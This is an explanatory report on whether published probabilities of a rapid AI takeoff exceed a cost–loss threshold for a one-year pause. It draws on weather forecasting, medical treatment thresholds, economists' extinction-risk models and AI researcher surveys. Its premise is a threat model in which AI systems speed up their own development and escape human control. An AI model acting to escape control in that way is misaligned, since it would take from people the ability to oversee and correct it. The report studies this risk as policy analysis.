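# Do published probabilities of rapid AI takeoff exceed the thresholds for pausing?

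## The cost–loss rule and how it applies to an AI pause

Under the cost–loss rule, a person should take a precaution against an uncertain harm when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. Meteorologists developed the rule for people who must act on uncertain forecasts, such as fruit growers and airport operators. Physicians use a similar rule when they must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis.

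The cost–loss rule also applies to the dispute over whether to pause AI development. Some AI researchers fear that AI systems could begin to speed up their own development and escape human control. The same systems might also bring very large gains in income and health. A temporary pause might lower the danger, but it would delay the gains. Under the rule, a pause is justified if the probability of a rapid AI takeoff exceeds the pause threshold, p*. Researchers, forecasters and prediction platforms have published many credences (stated probabilities) for events of this sort, and the dispute depends partly on whether these exceed p*.

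### The rule in weather forecasting

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the rule to a 1922 article by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier published a formal derivation in 1955, and Allan Murphy used the rule in 1966 and 1977 to work out what probability forecasts are worth to the people who receive them. The rule applies to someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather that may or may not arrive. Protection costs C in either case. Without protection, bad weather causes a loss L and good weather causes none.

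| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the event. A person who protects against it pays C whether or not it happens. A person who does not protect pays L if it happens and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L. Protecting costs less on average when C < p × L, or equivalently when p > C/L. The threshold is therefore p* = C/L, where the two actions cost the same on average.

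A grower can pay 100 to protect a crop worth 1,000 against frost. The threshold probability is 100/1,000, or 10%. If the forecast probability of frost is 5%, going unprotected costs 50 on average, so the grower should not pay for protection. At 20%, going unprotected costs 200 on average, so the grower should pay.

Real ratios are often lower than this. Richardson lists 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At such ratios, people should routinely protect themselves against events that will probably not happen, so a forecast of only the more likely outcome doesn't give them enough information. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a report for NASA, estimated the value of probabilities in 36-hour precipitation forecasts for Seattle. A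 user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.10 would save about 9% of L per forecast by acting on probabilities instead of a plain wet-or-dry forecast, while a user with a ratio of 0.50 would save nothing.

The simple table leaves out several things that matter for AI, including that protection is seldom complete. Thompson's survey of American farms and businesses put yearly weather losses at about $12.7 billion, of which adequate warnings could have averted about $5.3 billion. Richardson handles this by letting all four cells of the table take different values. The threshold is then the cost of acting when no event occurs, divided by the part of the loss that the action can prevent.

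The plain rule also suits someone who faces the same choice many times and can absorb a run of losses. Thompson thought that many users could not, because a few large losses in a row would wipe out their capital. He proposed a more cautious tactic for them, under which a Seattle user with a ratio of 0.40 would protect whenever the forecast probability was 0.25 or higher. Richardson reaches a similar result by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much a person prefers one outcome to another. If the best outcome (no expense) has a utility of 1 and the worst (the loss L) has a utility of 0, the threshold is 1 minus the utility of having paid C. A grower indifferent to risk would rate a payment of 100 at 0.90, which gives the same 10% threshold as the plain rule. If losing the crop meant losing the farm, the grower might rate the payment at 0.95 and act above 5%. A decision about AI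 comes once and the possible loss is very large, which is at least some reason to think that the plain ratio sets the threshold too high.

Finally, the forecasts must be reliable, meaning that events forecasters put at 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Richardson notes that users can correct for a consistent bias by relabelling the probabilities. Nobody can do this directly for a fast AI takeoff, because none has ever happened.

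### The treatment threshold in medicine

Physicians arrived at much the same rule for deciding when to treat. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described a therapeutic threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. The threshold is the probability of disease at which a clinician with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. If B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a benefit nine times the harm, where treatment is right if the probability of disease is above 10%. The grower has the same ratio, and so the same threshold, because needless protection costs 100 and protection on a night of frost saves a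 net 900, the 1,000 loss avoided less the 100 paid.

Doctors do not follow the formula exactly. In the same study, 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians, read case descriptions of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the rule implies. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than calculation alone.

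Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a third option of testing first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test between them, letting the result decide. Governments weighing an AI pause could similarly pay for better evidence before committing themselves, an option the two-action rule leaves out.

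### Intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and pause

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research makes AI progress at least several times faster. People now set the direction of this research, and their number and skill limit its speed. If AI systems could do the whole job, developers could run many copies at once, and the next generation of systems would arrive sooner and do the research better still. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that once machines can produce ideas, the supply of human researchers may no longer limit economic growth. The loop could stall, because experiments need computing power and time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

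In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or a few years. The usual explanation of how this could happen is an intelligence explosion, but an intelligence explosion might not produce a fast takeoff, because research could speed up several times over and still hit a ceiling well short of far superhuman systems. Speed matters because a transition that took decades would leave people time to notice failures and correct them. Some sources define a fast takeoff by the speed of AI research, and others by the number of years between two levels of capability.

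A pause is a temporary halt, lasting one year unless stated otherwise, to the training of more capable frontier models, the most advanced AI systems of their time. Existing systems stay in use, so the world keeps its current benefits but waits longer for new ones. Developers and governments could spend the year on safety research, testing and writing rules. The pause might achieve little if some developers ignored it or if everyone quickly made up the lost progress once it ended.

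### The threshold for a pause

In the grower's table, frost destroys the crop and protection saves it. Neither holds for AI. A fast takeoff might end well, and a pause might not prevent a catastrophe. The loss that a pause averts is therefore a product of three quantities:

L = q × V × e

Here q is the conditional catastrophe probability, the chance that a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe if nobody pauses. V is the size of the catastrophe, and e is the effectiveness of the pause, the share of the expected catastrophe loss that it would avert. A pause that halved the expected loss would have an e of 0.5. The fixed cost of the pause, c, includes delayed products and enforcement, and the world pays it whether or not a takeoff was coming. Both c and V are measured in years of world output, so their units cancel, and a c of 0.01 means 1% of what the world produces in a year.

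| | Fast takeoff was coming | No fast takeoff was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | c + (1 − e) × q × V | c |
| No pause | q × V | 0 |

With p as the probability of a fast takeoff, the pause costs less on average when c + p × (1 − e) × q × V < p × q × V. The terms on the right that e does not affect cancel against those on the left, and what remains is c < p × q × V × e. Hence

p* = c / (q × V × e)

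Suppose that frost kills the grower's crop only half the time (q = 0.5) and that heaters save 80% of what frost would have killed (e = 0.8). The loss averted falls from 1,000 to 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 400, and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The threshold p* is inversely proportional to each of the three factors, so someone who thinks a pause would be half as effective needs twice the probability to support it. If p* is above 1, no probability of takeoff is high enough to justify the pause. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) divides the harm of a treatment by its efficacy times the illness the disease would cause, so efficacy takes the place of e and expected illness the place of q × V.

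The formula leaves out the benefits of AI that a pause would delay. Jones argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same future in which it raises living standards enormously, so a pause that delays the danger also delays the gains. The pause imposes this cost, the forgone benefit b, only if a takeoff was coming. Adding b to the top left cell of the table changes the threshold to c / (q × V × e − b). If b is small compared with the averted loss, the formula without b is close enough. If b is at least as large as the averted loss, a pause is not worthwhile, however probable the takeoff.

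Jones's condition for stopping AI has the same structure, with the growth given up as the cost and the lives as the loss. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption at a yearly rate g and has a yearly probability δ of ending humanity. Society should stop when δ exceeds g/v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. His ratio can't substitute for p* because it applies to a full stop, not a delay. It also contains no q, because the event in his model is extinction itself.

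### Matching a published credence to the threshold

A probability estimate can be compared with the threshold p* only if both concern the same event, cover the same time window and are based on the same assumption about whether anyone pauses.

The choice of event matters because q is the chance of catastrophe given a fast takeoff under one particular definition. A credence that AI will match humans at every task also covers slow takeoffs, so it is at best an upper limit on the probability of a fast one. The opposite mistake is to use a credence that already includes the catastrophe, such as p(doom), a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The same problem arises in medicine with recurrent blood clots, which doctors diagnose only when the clot appears, even though the clot is the outcome that treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018)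 warn that using the usual threshold then counts the illness twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. They propose treating the disease as certain and setting a threshold for the outcome alone. Applied to AI, this removes q, so p(doom) should be compared with c / (V × e), which is lower than p* because q is below 1.

The probability should cover the same period as the decision. A grower deciding whether to light the heaters tonight needs the probability of frost tonight. The probability of frost at some point this spring is higher, and using it would lead the grower to burn fuel on mild evenings. Similarly, a pause has a starting date and a length, and c and e are estimated for that pause. The probability of takeoff by some distant year includes takeoffs that a one-year pause starting today might hardly affect. It could still be used, but only with a lower e, averaged over the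 whole period. Cumulative probabilities never fall as the window lengthens, so using too long a window without lowering e tends to favour the pause.

In the cost–loss formula, p is the probability of a fast takeoff if nobody pauses, just as the medical threshold for an outcome applies to the patient's risk without treatment. Meteorology doesn't need this condition, because frost does not depend on what the grower does. AI development does depend on what governments and companies do, and a forecaster may already have allowed for a pause. If a forecaster puts the chance of a pause at r and expects a pause to rule out a takeoff within the window, the published probability is (1 − r) × p, which is lower than p. Readers can recover p by dividing the published figure by 1 − r, provided that the forecaster has also stated r.

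## Pause thresholds from published estimates of cost and loss

In the formula p* = c / (q × V × e), published work supports a value for V, the size of the catastrophe, fairly well and gives a rough guide to c, the fixed cost of a pause. Estimates of q, the conditional probability of catastrophe, and e, the effectiveness of a pause, are much closer to guesses, so it makes sense to calculate several thresholds and see how far apart they are.

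### Four reference thresholds

Suppose that an unpaused fast takeoff has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe (q = 0.1), and that a one-year pause would avert a fifth of the expected loss (e = 0.2). If a takeoff is coming, the pause averts an expected 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the loss from a catastrophe (V). If V is 100 years of world output, that is 2 years of output. A pause that costs 1% of a year's output (c = 0.01) is then worth its cost when the probability of takeoff exceeds 0.01/2 = 0.5%. Other values of c and V give three more thresholds.

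| | V = 100 years of output | V = 10 years of output |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01 | 0.5% | 5% |
| c = 0.05 | 2.5% | 25% |

The highest threshold is fifty times the lowest. Someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 10% should favour a pause in three of the four cases and oppose it in the last.

### How well published figures support the inputs

The evidence for V comes from the dollar value that governments put on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so a life is worth about 118 years of output per person. If the same ratio holds in other countries, the death of everyone now alive would cost about 118 years of world output. A catastrophe ten years away would cost less because people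 alive today would have fewer years left to lose. Jones adjusts for this, using a discount rate of 1% a year, which lowers the loss to about 80 years of output, or 120 years of consumption. A V of 100 is therefore a fair figure for human extinction if only people now alive count, and any weight on future generations raises it.

A V of 10 needs a different justification. A catastrophe that killed one person in twelve would cost about that much. So would extinction, if people valued their lives far less than the official figure implies, and Covid-19 provides some evidence that they do. Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the response had removed the whole risk, and if 4% was the most Americans were willing to pay, the implied value of everyone's life would be 0.04/0.003, or about 13 years of output. The true figure is probably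 higher, since the response removed only part of the risk. Jones also says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. His earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%, which implies about 64 years.

Direct estimates of c are scarce. The Covid loss probably overstates the cost in the year of the pause, because it came from people and businesses cutting back across the whole economy, while a pause leaves existing AI systems in use. This suggests that 0.05 is near the top of the plausible range for that year. A pause could still cost that much if its effects lasted, since world output 0.5% lower for ten years also adds up to 0.05.

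Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the cost of delay for AI services alone. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. In one policy, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its normal development path, up to a year late, and gives any spare computing power to more safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, or 0.65 of an average year's services. If those services averaged 2% of world output, the loss would be 0.013 years of output, and if they averaged 8%, it would be 0.052. These losses roughly match the reference values of c. But Gan's scenario begins when AI has already automated software engineering, so a takeoff is under way. Part of the 13% would be lost only in a takeoff, and belongs in b, the forgone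 benefit.

Gan's scenario also has a value for e, 89%, because the policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If safety research has less than 57% of the productivity that Gan fitted, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within their limits.

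Jones's 2025 paper implies a much lower e. His baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Spending 5% of a year's GDP would then remove only about 1.7% of the risk. These values are assumptions too, and a pause may do more than money, since it gives researchers time and holds back the systems they are trying to make safe. With V at 100 and c at 0.05, Gan's figure for e gives a threshold of 0.6% and Jones's gives 29%. An e of 20% lies between their two figures and is illustrative.

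In *How Much Should We Spend*, Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the questions were not about fast takeoff. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) split p(doom) into steps: AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives, it takes over major decisions, and its goals fail to match human interests, either at once or later. They choose numbers for these steps that reproduce various public estimates of p(doom). If such AI arrives, the chance of catastrophe in their nine scenarios ranges from 0.02% to 100%. They say the numbers are their own illustrations and that they know of no expert estimates of the separate steps.

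### Correcting for forgone benefits

The reference thresholds leave out the forgone benefit b, the price of postponing a takeoff's gains, which the world pays only if a takeoff was coming. This adds p × b to the average cost of a pause, which is then worthwhile when

c + p × b < p × q × V × e

The threshold therefore becomes

p* = c / (q × V × e − b)

No probability justifies the pause once b reaches the averted loss, and the threshold can exceed 100% before that. With V at 10 and c at 0.05, the threshold exceeds 100% once b is above 0.15.

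A b of 0.1, about five weeks of world output, hardly changes the thresholds for V = 100, where the averted loss is 2 years. When V is 10, the averted loss is 0.2 years, so subtracting b halves it and doubles the thresholds to 10% and 50%.

| c | V | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.7% of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.53% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 7.7% |
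| 0.05 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 38% |

The last column is based on an estimate of how many people might die because of a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of the world's population. He argues that AI far more capable than humans could cure disease and ageing. If a successful takeoff would end all of these deaths, the loss from a year's delay would be 0.78% of V. Allowing for the 10% of takeoffs that end in catastrophe lowers this to 0.7%. The pause averts a loss of 2% of V, so its net benefit is 1.3% of V, and all four thresholds rise by about half.

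V appears on both sides of the comparison because the same price of life has to apply to people who die in a catastrophe and people who die waiting for a cure. Using a low price for the first group and a high price for the second would make almost any pause look bad. The 0.7% is near the upper end for lives lost to ordinary causes, since even very capable AI might not prevent all of those deaths. It leaves out economic growth, which a delay would also postpone.

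### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Several economists have compared the benefits and dangers of AI by asking whether to build it. They imagine a planner who maximises everyone's welfare and must choose between an ordinary future and a richer but riskier one. They then calculate the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept in return for the gains.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones assumes that without advanced AI, consumption grows 2% a year and the death rate is 1% a year. With advanced AI, consumption grows 10% a year, but there is a one-time risk that the AI kills everyone when it goes into use. He values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on a $10 million value of life spread over 40 remaining years, or $250,000 a year, and annual consumption of about $40,000 a person.

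The ceiling depends mostly on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility is bounded, meaning that welfare approaches a maximum as consumption grows.

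| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, the bound on welfare limits how much extinction risk the planner should accept. Measured in years of today's consumption, with future generations included at a discount, the ordinary future is worth 325, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 350. The planner should therefore risk no more than 25/350, or 7.1%, for unlimited wealth. Growth of 10% a year adds 17 of the possible 25, so the ceiling is 4.9%. With γ close to 1, the AI future is worth about one and a half times the ordinary one, and the planner would accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction to reach it.

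If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists mostly use values above 1. But a small increase in risk can also make a planner with log utility (γ = 1) refuse the AI entirely. In his simplest model, the planner stops when the yearly risk of extinction exceeds g/v, which at 10% growth and today's living standards is 10%/6, or 1.7%. A planner with log utility who faces a yearly risk of 1% runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but at 2% never starts it.

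Longer lives raise the ceiling on acceptable risk even when utility is bounded. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the ceiling at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and the planner is accepting some risk of death in exchange for a longer life.

Growiec and Prettner get much lower ceilings. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without the AI and up to 40% with it. With 30% growth, a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5, the planner should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the April 2026 version has 0.0028%, but this is a slip, since the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction and the later discussion gives 0.28%.) The ceiling is 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. They prefer values above 1, citing estimates from people's actual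 behaviour, but warn that applying such a utility function to human extinction is largely untested.

Bounded utility alone cannot explain a ceiling as low as 0.28%, since Jones gets 4.9% with a higher γ. Much of the gap comes from how highly each model values life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their ceilings for γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 are all consistent with people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's calibration. Using Jones's value in their model, with growth, discounting and risk aversion unchanged, raises the ceiling from 0.28% to about 16%. This is a strong reason not to treat 0.28% as the economists' answer.

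With the same baseline settings, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the danger grew with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build AI.

Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the ceiling. In Growiec and Prettner's log case, cutting the rate from 3% to 1% raises the ceiling from 45% to 69%, because the welfare gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening and a patient planner gives more weight to later years. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the ceiling from 0.28% to 0.22%. Welfare eventually approaches the same maximum under fast and slow growth, so faster growth only gets people there sooner, while extinction loses all the years that follow. Jones finds the same pattern for infinite consumption at γ = 2, where lower discounting cuts the ceiling from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate,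 lower discounting raises the ceiling from 30% to 91%, because a patient planner puts great weight on people living longer.

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The benefit of spending is the risk, times the share of it that spending can remove, times the value of life, which is the same product as p × q × e × V in the pause formula. With a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. With a 0.5% risk, it is 8.3%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level averaged slightly above 8% over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, but was zero in about a third of them. In those cases, the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it.

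Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most cases. Over ten years, that adds up to 0.1 years of output, twice the higher reference value of c. A pause would therefore be justified by this standard if it reduced the risk as much as the spending would.

### Bostrom's case for accepting more risk

Bostrom's thresholds are much higher because he counts only people now alive and measures the gains in years of life. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building the AI at once would then give people a longer life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

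The ceiling depends heavily on the size of the medical gain and on the discount rate. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, or 33%. At a discount rate of 3% a year, distant centuries count for little, and the 97% ceiling falls to about 44%. Bostrom also lets extra years lose value as lives get longer, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. This curvature is mild, leaves utility unbounded, and by itself would lower the ceiling only to about 93%.

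Most of Bostrom's paper concerns when to launch AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In his models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Discounting favours a later launch because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life. But if life after AI would also be much better than life now, discounting favours an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants that better life soon.

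How much a pause achieves also depends on its timing. Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after human-level AI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A pause today would come before safety work speeds up, which implies a lower e. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

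Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today, and finds it out of character. That decision gives no weight to future generations, whose loss is the main reason many people fear extinction. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that his analysis is partial. He says he originally planned to cover the aim of minimising existential risk as well, and that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors.

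Averaging life expectancy has another problem. A 97% chance that everyone dies has the same average as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years, but most people would reject the second outright. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people see these differently, which could justify lower ceilings.

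### From a ceiling on p(doom) to a pause threshold

Dividing a ceiling on p(doom) by q, the probability that a fast takeoff ends in extinction, gives a ceiling on the probability of takeoff. If q is 10% and extinction can happen in no other way, a p(doom) ceiling of 0.28% becomes a takeoff ceiling of 2.8%. Jones's 4.9% becomes 49%. His 35% becomes 350%, so even a certain takeoff would not stop the planner from building.

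This conversion assumes that the gains from AI arrive with or without a takeoff. If they come only from a takeoff, as Jones's point about their correlation with the danger suggests, building makes a difference only in the futures where a takeoff happens. The probability of takeoff then doesn't affect the decision, and the planner should compare the ceiling directly with q. At q = 10% and a ceiling of 0.28%, the planner would never build, however unlikely a takeoff might be.

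A ceiling of this kind is also the wrong test for a one-year pause, because it applies to a choice between accepting the risk and giving up all of AI's later benefits, and a pause gives up only one year of them. Jones leaves delay out of his calculation and says it may be best to wait until the risk cannot fall any further, at which point his ceilings apply.

The table adds a one-year delay to the models to show how large the difference is. It assumes that the delay removes a fifth of the risk and has no fixed cost, and that people live as they would without advanced AI until the AI is launched. The last column is the risk of extinction at launch above which waiting is better than launching at once.

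| Gain from AI | Ceiling if the choice is now or never | Risk above which a one-year pause pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 1.01 | 35% | 3.3% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | 3.0% |
| 30% growth, γ = 1.5, year of life worth 430 | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 11% |
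| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% | 9.7% |

In every row, the pause becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk than the ceiling, above which AI should not be built at all. With 10% growth and γ = 2, for example, a planner who faces a 3% risk should build the AI but wait a year first. This result depends on e. If the year removed only about 2% of the risk, the pause threshold in that row would rise to about 4.9%, the same as the ceiling.

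The last column gives values of q, because the models assume that the AI brings its full benefits unless it kills everyone. At the reference q of 10%, the pause passes every test except Bostrom's without discounting, which it narrowly fails because b exceeds the averted loss. In that case, no probability of takeoff could justify the pause.

Much of this failure comes from a simplification in Bostrom's model, which has 1 person in 40 die every year from the start to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to only about 1 person in 130 a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, so a one-year delay would cause fewer deaths than the model implies. Using the actual death rate for that year and changing nothing else lowers the 11% to about 3.4%. The correction is smaller for longer delays because today's population would age in the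 meantime.

Converting these values of q back into a probability of takeoff requires including the fixed cost again. In the model with 10% growth and γ = 2, a takeoff with a q of 10% makes a one-year pause worth about 6.7 years of consumption, after subtracting 0.65 years for the postponed growth. If consumption equals output, as in Jones's 2025 model, fixed costs of 0.01 and 0.05 give thresholds of 0.15% and 0.75%. These are lower than the reference thresholds of 0.5% and 2.5%, mainly because Jones's planner counts future generations, which raises V to about 340.

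When the year ends, the planner faces the same choice again. If each further year removed another fifth of the remaining risk, a planner with γ = 2 who began at 10% would keep pausing for about eleven years, until the risk fell below 0.9%. Safety research would probably not keep reducing risk at that rate, so each extension would be worth less than the one before. A low threshold for the first year of a pause is therefore weak evidence that a fifth year would be worthwhile.

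## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and included three questions about an intelligence explosion. Answers to one averaged about 44%, which is above all four reference thresholds for a pause (0.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 25%). However, none of the three questions was about the chance of a fast takeoff in the next few years. Multiplying the answers by the survey's 10% probability that human-level AI arrives by 2027 gives 1% to 4.4%, which is above only one or two of the thresholds.

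### The 2023 survey and its three questions

The organisers invited people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues: the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 invitations went to working addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the survey. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions and at most one of the three on an intelligence explosion, so only about 300 people answered each of these three.

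In the argument question, respondents chose one of five bands to show how likely they found an argument "to be broadly correct". The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years.

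For the other two questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will exist at some point". HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the speed-up question, respondents estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. In the superintelligence question, they estimated the chance of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions". They answered both questions for the first two years after HLMI and for the first thirty.

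| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument is broadly correct | 299 | Median in the 41–60% band |
| Dramatic speed-up after HLMI | 298 | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| Superintelligence after HLMI | 282 | Median 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

The two-year superintelligence question is the closest match to a fast takeoff, because it has a starting level, a finishing level and a time limit. The match is still loose because the question explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so AI that only equalled people at a tiny fraction of the price would count. The speed-up question covers technology in general, which could advance quickly without any system becoming far superhuman.

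The two-year limit is also strict, since a fast takeoff can last a few years. A Weibull curve fitted through the two medians gives a probability of about 20% for superintelligence within five years of HLMI, and about 35% for a dramatic speed-up. The 35% is fairly close to the 44% average on the argument question, which also has a five-year limit, so the two groups of respondents seem to have had broadly similar views. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it had a substantial chance of happening.

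These views have hardly changed over time. In the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the only median that changed across 2016, 2022 and 2023 was the probability of superintelligence within thirty years, which rose from 50% to 60%. From 2022 to 2023 alone, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The progress that led researchers to expect HLMI much sooner apparently did not change their views about what would follow it.

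### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

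The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. The median p(doom) rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The press coverage does not make clear whether the 2024 survey repeated the three explosion questions. If it did, its answers supersede those of 2023. The change would probably be small, since the medians have long been stable, but that is a guess. Even the 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

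### Why the mean matters and not the median

The bands of the argument question can be turned into an average by treating every answer as the midpoint of its band.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Midpoint | Share × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 23% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 30.5% | 7.3% |
| 41–60% | 24% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
| 61–80% | 20% | 70.5% | 14.1% |
| 81–100% | 9% | 90.5% | 8.1% |
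| Mean | | | about 44% |

The mean would be 34% if all respondents had meant the bottom of the band they chose, and 54% if they had all meant the top. Both exceed 25%, the highest reference threshold. But counting forgone benefits (b) of 0.1 years of output raises that threshold to 50%, which the mean may not exceed.

The cost–loss rule calls for the mean because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of the event. Suppose a grower can protect a crop worth 1,000 from frost by spending 100 on heating, which makes the threshold 10%. Three equally trustworthy forecasters put the chance of frost at 2%, 2% and 41%. The expected losses without heating are 20, 20 and 410, an average of 150, so the grower should heat. The mean probability, 15%, is above the threshold and leads to that decision, while the median, 2%, does not.

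The same reasoning applies to the 299 researchers. With V at 100 years of output, a pause averts a loss of 2 years of output if a takeoff is coming. The expected loss averted is 0.2 years using the probabilities in the lowest band, 1.8 years using those in the highest, and about 0.88 years (2 × 44%) on average across all respondents. If the 29% who answered above 60% had all chosen 41–60% instead, the median would stay in the same band, but the mean would fall to about 36% and the expected loss averted to about 0.72 years.

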